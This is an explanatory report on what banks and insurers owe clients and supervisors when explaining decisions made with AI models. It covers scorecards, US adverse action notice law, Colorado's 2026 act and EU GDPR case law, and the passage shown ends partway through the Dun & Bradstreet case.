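# Explaining automated financial decisions: what clients are owed and what professionals need from AI tools

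## Who explains what to whom when a machine takes part in a financial decision?

Banks, insurers and investment firms use statistical models and other kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) to decide whom to lend to, what premium to charge and which investments to recommend. Some of these systems decide alone, while others advise a member of staff who makes the decision. The practice predates the current generation of chatbots. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Bank for International Settlements, notes that financial firms have used AI for many years, and singles out credit and insurance underwriting, fraud detection and customer support.

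Explaining an automated decision means describing how the system reached its result, or why the firm was right to act on it. Laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require firms to give some explanation of this kind to the people they make decisions about, and supervisors expect firms to understand their own models. Complex models make both harder, because even their builders often cannot trace how the model reached a particular result in terms a person can follow.

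### A refused loan

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks her bank for a £12,000 loan to buy a van. The bank runs her application through a credit model bought from an outside company. The model returns a low score, a loan officer looks at the file and agrees with the score, and the bank refuses the loan.

The electrician is the bank's client, even though it turned down her application. She wants to know which facts counted against her so that she can correct a wrong record, dispute the decision, change her finances before she applies again, or try another lender. She cannot inspect the model, and would probably learn little if she could.

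Before anyone has decided, the loan officer asks whether the score fits this applicant. He may know something that the model has no input for, such as a maintenance contract the applicant signed last month. He can override the score, ask for more documents or send the case to a senior colleague.

The bank handles thousands of applications, so it needs to know whether the model ranks applicants properly and lawfully. It can restrict the model, replace it or press its maker for changes, but it cannot hand over responsibility for using it. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the board and senior management are ultimately accountable for what a firm does with AI.

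The supplier of a model knows how it was built and can fix a fault for every bank at once, but sees little of what happens after the sale. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which writes standards for its members, suggests that insurers report serious findings from their own tests to the developer.

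The last party is the supervisor, who can examine the bank's records and demand changes but does not decide the electrician's case. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks test, document and monitor their models, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand.

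### Buying a service and working with a tool

In one of the two relationships in this story, a seller answers to a buyer who cannot see inside the service. The bank is the seller to the electrician, and the supplier is the seller to the bank. The seller knows more than the buyer and has reasons to say little. Rivals could copy the model, applicants could learn to game it, and a written reason can later become evidence in a lawsuit.

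The bank is in an awkward position between the model's supplier and the client. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms that responded reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. IAIS gives the example of bought-in credit scores, where an insurer finds it hard to examine how the scores were produced because the seller protects that information as intellectual property. IAIS still expects the insurer to remain accountable for explaining its decisions to clients, whatever tools it used. A bank under the same expectation can tell the electrician only what it has learned from its supplier or worked out by testing the model from outside.

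The loan officer's relationship to the model is different. He must decide whether to accept its output, and the model is not a party to any agreement, has no interest in hiding how it works and cannot be held responsible for a mistake. Accepting a wrong score that he had the means to doubt is over-reliance. If he overrides a sound score, the bank makes a bad loan or loses a good one.

An explanation that serves the client well may therefore tell the professional nothing new. "You use 85% of your card limits" is useful to the electrician, but the loan officer has already read it in the file. He would rather know how well the model performs for self-employed people with irregular income. One of the sample messages that IAIS offers to insurers gives a client this kind of information about reliability. In it, a chatbot states that it is 85% confident in its answer about a policy and offers to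 connect the user with a human agent. The message gives no reasons for the answer, but it helps the user decide whether to rely on it.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes a related point about EU law. He distinguishes the AI Act provisions that help a firm interpret the output of a system it uses from what a business owes a consumer. The supervisor fits neither relationship, since it doesn't buy from the bank or use the score, and it can compel the bank to open its files.

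### Scorecards, machine-learned models and language models

How much anyone can explain depends on the kind of system. The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which awards points for a handful of facts, adds them up and compares the sum with a pass mark. With invented figures, the electrician's might look like this:

| Item | Her record | Points | Most points available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
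| Years with the bank | 7 | 60 | 60 |
| Yearly income | £31,000 | 45 | 80 |
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 15 | 90 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | | 140 | 330 |

If the pass mark is 180, she falls 40 points short, and anyone can work out where she lost them with simple addition. Statisticians usually derive the points from a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, here the probability that a borrower will fail to repay.

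A machine-learned credit model starts from similar data, often with many more items, and a program searches past loans for the patterns that best separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. One common design adds up the results of several hundred decision trees, each a chain of if-then questions. A person can follow one tree, but in the sum of hundreds, the effect of 85% card use depends on income, the age of the account and a dozen other items. It may lower one applicant's score sharply and barely change another's, so a table cannot list a fixed number of points for card use. Neural networks are even harder to follow, with thousands of parameters (numbers set during training) that interact across several layers. Firms accept the loss of clarity because such models can predict better, though Górski notes that lenders often prefer simple models that their staff can work with easily.

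A language model continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time, as it has learned to do from enormous quantities of writing. The loan officer might ask one to summarise the electrician's accounts for the past three years. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next piece and randomly draws one of the likely candidates, so the same request can produce two different summaries. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute false statements, or "hallucinations", to an unlikely draw in extreme cases, although a model can also assign a high probability to a false statement. They add that outsiders find it hard to assess how a model will behave even when its developer publishes the parameters.

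At the end of 2024, Crisanto and colleagues found that financial firms mostly used such models to raise staff productivity, and that relatively few uses involved customers directly or carried high risk. Supervisors' rules for ordinary models do not automatically cover these models. For example, the US guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), according to a summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

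### One case or the whole model

A local explanation covers one decision, such as "We refused your loan because of your card use and a missed payment." A global explanation covers the whole model, such as "Card use has the largest influence on scores across all our applicants." Clients mostly want local explanations, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe, while developers, validators (the staff who test a model independently of its makers) and regulators care more about global ones. Neither type can replace the other, because an item that matters greatly on average may have played no part in a particular applicant's refusal, and even a hundred correct explanations to clients do not show that the model is sound.

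Explanations also differ in where they come from. The scorecard is an interpretable model, so reading it row by row explains how it works. A neural network or a large collection of trees needs a separate procedure to explain it afterwards, called a post hoc method. Some of these methods vary the inputs and record how the output responds, while others fit a simpler model to the complicated one. A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) also distinguishes interpretable components from post hoc methods.

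The vocabulary is less settled than the division. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. They report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reverses the two terms.

The term "interpretable" also doesn't specify who must be able to understand the model. Górski counts logistic regression as interpretable because a person with enough expertise can understand it, but the formula would be little help to the electrician if the bank sent it to her. Even experts can follow only so much. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can grasp only about seven rules at once. By that measure, a decision tree with two hundred branches is too complex to understand, even though it is called interpretable. They treat explainability as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on the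 context and on who is assessing the model.

### Competing definitions of explainability

There is no generally agreed definition of explainability, and existing definitions imply different recipients. In 2021, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and four other US agencies defined it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs" in a consultation, the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. This definition names no recipient and, as part of a request for comments, isn't binding. The agencies' concerns included legal compliance and audit, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shearman & Sterling Discusses Financial Regulators’ Request on How Firms Use AI* (2021), and the definition suits people who do that work. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, named a recipient in its examiners'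 handbook the same year, defining explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, focuses instead on the people affected by an outcome. Under its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, explainability means enabling them to understand, in plain language, how the system arrived at the outcome, so that those it harms can challenge it. Here the electrician receives the explanation. However, the OECD asks for the factors and logic behind an outcome only "to the extent practicable".

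The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Its *SS1/23* (2023) applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects model risk to be higher where a model is difficult to explain in non-technical terms, or where its output is hard to anticipate from its input. Non-technical explanations matter to clients too, but *SS1/23* concerns the running of the bank, so their natural recipients here are the managers and directors who answer for models they did not build.

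IAIS defines meaningful explanations as "understandable, transparent and relevant insights" into how a system makes decisions or predictions, and says their content should depend on who receives them. A policyholder should get the main factors behind a premium in plain words. An auditor or supervisor should get an account of data collection and processing, the importance of each input, and the reasons for technical choices.

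The same document can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another, so calling a system "explainable" means little without specifying to whom. A complete printout of the model's formula and weights shows how inputs produce outputs, but the electrician could not use it. A clear letter about her card use and missed payment would meet the OECD's definition but give a validator almost no information about the model.

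*What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists six kinds of explanation by subject matter: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Only the rationale explanation concerns the reasons for a result in the narrow sense.

### What an explanation is for

Recipients need different explanations partly because they want to do different things with them. The simplest use is to correct an error. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name. Without it, the electrician earns 100 points on that row instead of 20, her total rises to 220 and she passes. To discover the error, she needs to see the specific record and its source; "credit history" alone would not be enough. IAIS expects insurers to let clients correct or supplement the data behind a decision, including data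 from third parties, and to let them reach a human.

If the record is right, she may still contest the decision by arguing that the bank should not have relied on that fact or given it so much weight. In Górski's example, the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% to a loan refusal. The statement that he would have got the loan at 50 is useless as advice, because he can't change his age, but it may be valuable evidence in a discrimination case.

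Górski also argues that even an accurate list of factors does not give the client enough to contest. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it), and holds that a lender owes the client a justification as well, meaning the legal and procedural grounds for the refusal. His argument rests on legal analysis and experience of building such systems, so whether clients would contest decisions more successfully is still untested. A justification is useful only alongside an accurate account of what the model did, because a bank can write a plausible justification for a refusal that the model produced for quite different reasons, and the client could not tell.

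Clients who want to improve their position need to know which facts they can change and by how much. On the invented scorecard, if cutting card use to 40% earned 55 points instead of 15, the electrician would reach exactly 180. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a textbook example of this kind of explanation, in which a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have secured the loan. That may be true, but it doesn't help an applicant who cannot raise her income by half.

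Such advice also rests on correlation. Low card use may be a sign of careful budgeting rather than a cause of repayment. If so, an applicant who pays off her cards with money from her brother improves her score without reducing the bank's risk.

An explanation can deter discrimination even if the client never acts on it, because a lender that must put its reasons in writing has an incentive to examine them first. But individual letters do little to reveal discrimination. IAIS warns that address, occupation and shopping habits in combination can closely track ethnicity or gender without the programmers noticing. The electrician cannot spot such a pattern because she sees only her own file, so someone has to compare outcomes across groups of applicants.

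Firms also want explanations so they can check the model for errors that would lose them money. An insurer whose system underestimates a class of risks collects premiums too small to cover the claims, and a lender whose system does the same makes loans that borrowers do not repay. Validators look for relationships that make no economic sense, such as a credit score that rises with missed payments, and for unusual individual cases that point to faulty data.

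These purposes can conflict. The OECD notes that reducing a model to the few variables a person can follow may make it less accurate. The OECD also does not generally extend transparency to source code or proprietary data. IAIS accepts that insurers may be unable to give consumers details of their fraud detection methods, since some of the people asking may be committing the fraud. The insurer's auditors and supervisors still need to see how the system works.

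## What must a lender in the United States tell an applicant it refuses?

A lender in the United States that refuses credit must tell the applicant its actual main reasons. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The same provision applies to lenders that use machine-learned models.

The details are in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it. A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), adds disclosures about credit reports and scores.

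### When a lender owes a notice

A lender must send a notice when it takes what Regulation B calls "adverse action". Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) lists the main kinds. These include refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested, and turning down an application for a higher limit. Closing an account or worsening its terms also counts, unless the change affects all or nearly all accounts of that class. A bank therefore owes a cardholder a notice if its model cuts her limit alone, but not if it raises the rate on all its cards.

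Suppose the electrician applies to an American bank for $12,000 and the bank offers her $9,000. If she accepts this counteroffer, the bank has taken no adverse action, but if she declines it, the bank owes her a notice. According to the CFPB, the same holds when they disagree over the interest rate, the length of the loan or the down payment. A bank that does not make van loans takes no adverse action by telling her so. Regulation B also excludes action a lender takes on an existing account because the borrower is behind on payments.

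The bank has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, an application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers. If she does not accept a counteroffer, the limit is 90 days. The bank can instead include its reasons in the counteroffer letter, and then it does not have to send a second notice.

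If documents are missing and the lender has too little information to decide, it can refuse the application as incomplete or write to the applicant asking for what is missing. If it has enough information, it must decide and give its actual reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* adds that when an applicant sends the missing papers after the deadline, the lender may process the application or require a new one. An applicant who expressly withdraws gets no notice.

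An informal enquiry can become an application for credit even if neither side calls it one. If a bank reviews a customer's details and tells her it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB considers that a denied application, and the bank must give her a notice.

The lender can print its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Businesses are owed somewhat less, and the business rules apply to the electrician because she wants the van for her trade. If a business has revenues of $1 million or less, the lender may announce the refusal orally and may explain the right to reasons when the business applies. The lender must tell a larger business its decision within a "reasonable time", and the business must ask in writing for the reasons. Lenders may follow the consumer rules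 for any business instead.

### What counts as a specific reason

Regulation B requires a lender to give a specific statement of the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender does not meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score on its scoring system. Both statements would be true of the electrician, who scored 140 points on the invented scorecard when she needed 180, but they would not tell her which facts lost her the points.

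The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB says in its interpretation that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate to and accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. When a lender refuses someone because of a score, it may name only factors in the scoring system and must include every one that was a principal reason. It must disclose such a factor even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, and may not replace it with one that sounds more sensible. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example.

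These requirements are easier to meet with a four-row scorecard than with a model that has several hundred inputs. On the scorecard, the electrician lost 80 of the available points for the missed payment and 75 for her card use, but only 35 for her income. In a large model, thirty inputs may each have lowered her score a little, and the interpretation does not define how much an input must contribute to count as a "principal" reason. It describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons and allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

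A lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank can write "share of card limits in use" without mentioning that her share was 85% or that 40% would have been enough. She will probably guess that her share was too high, but an applicant who reads "number of credit accounts" can't tell whether she has too many or too few. The federal notice therefore helps applicants look for mistakes in their records more than it helps them plan a better application.

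The following examples apply these rules to her case.

| What the bank writes | Adequate? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You did not meet our lending standards." | No | Regulation B rejects a bare reference to internal standards |
| "You did not reach the required score." | No | Regulation B rejects this formula too |
| "We used information from your credit report." | No | It identifies a source of information and gives no reason |
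| "Your application was incomplete." | No, if the bank had enough information to decide | The bank must give the reason for its actual decision |
| "Income." | No | It omits the two factors that cost her the most points |
| "Missed payment on a credit account; share of card limits in use." | Yes | It names the factors that weighed most in the score |

When a model and a person both take part in a decision, the reasons must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the electrician's score was low enough on its own to refuse her, the bank must take its reasons from the scorecard. If her score fell in a middle range where the loan officer decides, the reasons must come from both the score and his review. If she passed the scoring stage and he then refused her, the reasons must come only from the facts he reviewed, even if the model had scored the same facts. The bank cannot write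 an accurate refusal letter unless it has recorded which stage produced the refusal.

Some lenders also apply rules that refuse an applicant automatically, for example because of a bankruptcy. In that case the lender must name the fact that triggered the rule.

Applications often reach lenders through an intermediary, such as a car dealer who sends one application to several finance companies. A single notice may cover all the lenders, but it must either show which reasons belong to which lender or explain the applicant's right to ask for the reasons. A lender is not liable for the intermediary's mistakes in sending the notice if it gave the intermediary accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures against violations. The CFPB's interpretation has no similar provision for a lender that relied on its model's supplier.

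### Separate disclosures about credit reports and scores

The FCRA applies when a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and payment records. Its definition of adverse action includes Regulation B's and also covers insurance and employment. The lender must name the bureau, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name, the electrician needs this information to have it removed.

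If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It must list a fifth if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of the factors.

Lenders can easily confuse these key factors with the principal reasons that ECOA requires. According to the CFPB, listing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA duty, because they explain the bureau's score rather than the lender's decision. Suppose a bureau gives the electrician a middling score, mainly because her credit history is short. The bank's model combines that score with her account balances, and the bank refuses her because of repeated overdrafts. The bank must give the overdrafts as its reason for refusing her and list the short history as a key factor in her score, though both may appear in the same letter.

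If a bank refuses an applicant because her credit report shows unpaid debts, it must tell her that the debts were the reason. Disclosing only that it obtained and used the report is not enough.

### Models that the lender cannot explain

The interpretation dates from a time when lenders relied on scorecards. By the early 2020s, lenders were asking how it applied to models whose results they could not trace. The CFPB answered in two circulars, which are published statements of how it reads the law.

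In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give accurate reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the specific reasons, and that not understanding their own technology is no defense. In a footnote, it described post hoc explanation methods as approximations of the model. It expected lenders to be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which it thought might be impossible for some models.

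Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and addressed the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB said that lenders, who had treated the checklist as safe, may not choose the closest listed reason when the real one is missing. If a model lowered an applicant's score because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

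On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents, as part of an effort to reduce compliance burdens. Lenders still have the same duty because the circulars had not created it. ECOA still requires a statement of reasons, Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific, and the official interpretation requires them to describe the factors the lender actually scored. None of these provisions contains an exception for a lender that does not understand its model.

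The withdrawal matters more for the second circular than for the first. The conclusion that complexity is no excuse follows almost directly from the remaining text, but how much detail a reason needs is more open to argument. "Purchasing history" is not obviously too broad under an interpretation that allows "length of residence", so a lender that wants to use the broader label now has a better case than in 2024. The warning about approximations has also been withdrawn, but a lender still breaches the accuracy requirement if its approximation names the wrong factors.

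### Cases about inaccurate reasons

Applicants can sue under ECOA for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. One such suit reached a federal appeals court in 1983, after General Motors' finance company told a car buyer named Fischl that his "credit references are insufficient". The court held that this phrase did not reveal what was wrong with his application, and that using a sample checklist did not protect a lender if the options on it did not match the lender's reasons. The second circular applied much the same argument to algorithms forty years later.

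Regulators have also acted against lenders that gave false reasons for refusals. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million in penalties and compensation. It found that staff had singled out card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent and had given false reasons to those they refused. An explanation of Citibank's models would not have exposed this misconduct, because staff carried it out themselves.

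A case closer to automated lending came from Massachusetts, where the attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations in July 2025. She alleged that one of Earnest's models had used the average loan default rate of the college an applicant attended, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. She also alleged that its notices had not given refused applicants accurate reasons. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on these allegations. Accurate reasons matter in such a case because an applicant told only about her "credit history" would have no reason to ask whether the lender could lawfully count her college's default rate against her.

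### What the CFPB removed in 2026

The allegation about the college variable relied on the doctrine of disparate impact, also called the effects test. A policy that applies the same rules to everyone can still be unlawful under this test if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender either lacks a sufficient business justification or could have met its need in a less harmful way. The CFPB removed the test from Regulation B in a rule of 22 April 2026, in effect since 21 July. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes designed for particular groups.

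Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or sex. The rule did not change the notice duty, including who must receive reasons, how soon, and how specific the reasons must be. States can still apply their own discrimination laws.

The CFPB mainly argued that ECOA forbids discriminating "on the basis of" certain characteristics and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court had relied on to find disparate impact liability in other statutes. Supporters also argued that the disparate impact test pushed lenders to manage their results by group. On this view, dropping the test does not weaken the individual notice, because an applicant still learns the factors that counted against her and can still sue if the lender used them to hide intentional discrimination.

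Opponents pointed out that a Senate committee report from 1976 had endorsed an effects test and that regulators had applied one for decades. They also argued that keeping the notice requirement does not make up for losing the test. Whatever the merits of the CFPB's reading of the statute, they are right about this, because individual letters cannot reveal unequal outcomes between groups, and the effects test gave lenders a reason under federal law to compare those outcomes themselves.

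### Colorado's additional duties from 2027

Colorado has added duties of its own. In 2024 the state passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the legislature's official record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law is narrower than the first, dropping its procedures against algorithmic discrimination and the duty to publish a statement about AI on the firm's website, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026).

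The Act covers technology that processes personal data and produces scores, recommendations or similar output for decisions about individuals in areas such as lending. It applies when the output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A loan officer's sign-off on the score does not by itself exempt the bank. A language model that only summarises the electrician's accounts for the officer, and does not score her or recommend a decision, is outside the Act.

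Proving whether a score influenced a person is hard, and the Colorado Department of Law proposed a presumption in its draft rules of October 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the tool would count as an influence whenever the decision-maker saw its output and reached a matching decision, unless the firm could show otherwise. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a narrower presumption closer to the statute. Some speakers at the public hearing on 26 October wanted the standard to depend on how far the reviewer had relied on the tool, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, since an officer who studies the file and independently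 agrees with the score would look the same as one who copies it. Without a presumption, though, a firm could describe every copied score as independent judgement.

The lender's first duty is to give clear notice, before the decision, that it uses such technology and to explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice near the point of application, such as a link beside an online form, is enough.

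If the outcome is adverse, the lender has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The lender must give her a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. It must also explain her rights and how to use them.

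If the applicant asks, the lender must tell her how to obtain the personal data used in the decision and how to correct errors in it. She can have factual errors corrected, for example by having someone else's missed payment deleted, but this right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.

She can also ask for human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the job and have the authority to overturn the decision. He must look at the underlying evidence, know the principal factors behind the output, and not simply default to that output. ECOA gives a refused applicant no comparable right.

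### How Colorado's notice fits with the federal one

The disclosures listed in the Act mostly concern the technology and the data, and they do not expressly include reasons for the refusal. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the attorney general's draft rules published in August, would have required the principal reasons in specific terms. Like Regulation B, the draft did not allow a reference to internal policies alone, but it treated "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough.

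The August draft went beyond federal law in some respects. Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without giving further detail, but under the draft, if a score about the applicant was a principal reason for the decision, the firm had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a landlord doubles a deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, and must tell the tenant the score and that it was based on her rental history and credit score. If the firm had inferred something about the applicant, such as her socioeconomic status from her job history and location, it had to identify the inference. According to National Law Review, the October draft had similar requirements and also required the firm to name any factor that automatically disqualified the applicant.

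Lenders already send federal notices, and the Act is meant to spare them a second letter. A creditor that sends the notices required under ECOA and, where it applies, the FCRA complies with Colorado's notice provisions for the same decision, but only if the federal notice "also satisfies" them. An unchanged federal letter therefore does not comply. The Act's suggested addition is a brief statement that the technology materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and using the new rights. It is unclear whether that statement is always enough or whether the lender must put everything else on Colorado's list into the same letter. Financial firms at the October hearing complained that Colorado's requirements might duplicate or conflict with the federal rules.

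The Department adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains that they define financial and lending services to include managing existing loans and collecting debts. A borrower in arrears who is refused a repayment plan because of a model's score may therefore be entitled to a Colorado disclosure, even where Regulation B entitles her to none because it excludes delinquent accounts. To decide whether a review is "commercially reasonable", a firm must weigh the possible harm to the consumer against the cost and feasibility of the review and the availability of qualified staff. If it declines to review a decision, it must support that choice with specific evidence.

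Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so refused applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030, he must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. He has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions and asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the rules and the date the first obligations take effect.

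A lawsuit in Colorado's federal district court may delay enforcement further. In *xAI v. Weiser*, the AI company xAI challenged the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, which puts the deadline at 17 December 2026. By court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. As of late November, it was uncertain whether xAI would make the request. If it does, lenders may owe Colorado applicants the new notices in January 2027 while nobody can penalise lenders for omitting them.

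## What explanation can a person demand in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

European law has no close equivalent of the American adverse action notice. A lender in the European Union must tell a consumer that it has refused her credit, but it usually has to explain why only if she asks. Her oldest right to an explanation comes from data protection law and depends on whether a machine made the decision without meaningful human involvement. Newer rules on consumer credit and AI also cover decisions that staff make with a machine's help. The United Kingdom kept the EU's data protection law when it left and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

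### Information about an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, which a firm makes without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

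Article 15 lets anyone ask a firm for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. If the firm has made a solely automated decision about her, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the decision's significance and likely consequences. The firm normally has a month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require similar information without a request, but firms usually provide it around the time they collect the data, before there is a decision to explain.

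For years, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions create a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights by itself. National courts often required only general information. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required disclosure of only the weights a system gave its factors across all cases, and an Austrian court that took a similar view.

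If the electrician were given only the overall weights of the invented scorecard from the first section, she would learn that missed payments can lower an applicant's score by up to 100 points, but not that one missed payment had lowered hers by 80.

### When a credit agency's score is already the decision

On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument that credit agencies only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. Credit agencies had used this argument to answer requests under Article 15(1)(h). The CJEU's interpretation of EU law binds national courts.

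A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the individual items and their weights as a trade secret. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* recounts that a court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covers an agency that calculates a score when someone else relies heavily on it to decide about a contract.

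The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score and SCHUFA would not have had to give an explanation. The ruling also means that an agency in this position needs one of the three permissions in Article 22 to produce such scores.

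The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The ruling probably does not cover a bank that treats a score as one of several factors and often departs from it, but many lenders fall between these two practices.

A later Austrian case concerns a less serious refusal. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), a consumer association sued an online shop that used a credit rating to automatically withhold payment options such as instalments. The Austrian court asked the CJEU whether this is an automated decision under the GDPR. The answer may depend on how much the refusal matters to a shopper who can still pay immediately.

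Suppose the electrician's bank is in Vienna. If an outside agency calculates her score and the bank nearly always follows it, the agency owes her the information. If the bank runs a model it bought on its own computers, the bank calculates the score and is responsible for it. A supplier that never handles her data owes her nothing under the GDPR. If the loan officer has considered her file properly and does not simply follow the score, she can still get a copy of her data, but Article 15(1)(h) gives her no right to an explanation of the model's logic.

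### A telephone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough to pay it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets protected it from having to disclose more. It had already told CK her score and written that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score, and that the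 agency had to explain the logic or at least give adequate reasons for withholding it.

That judgment was final, but CK still received no further information. When she applied to have it enforced, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough. She challenged that decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what the agency had to hand over.

An expert appointed by the court said CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said she should also receive a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

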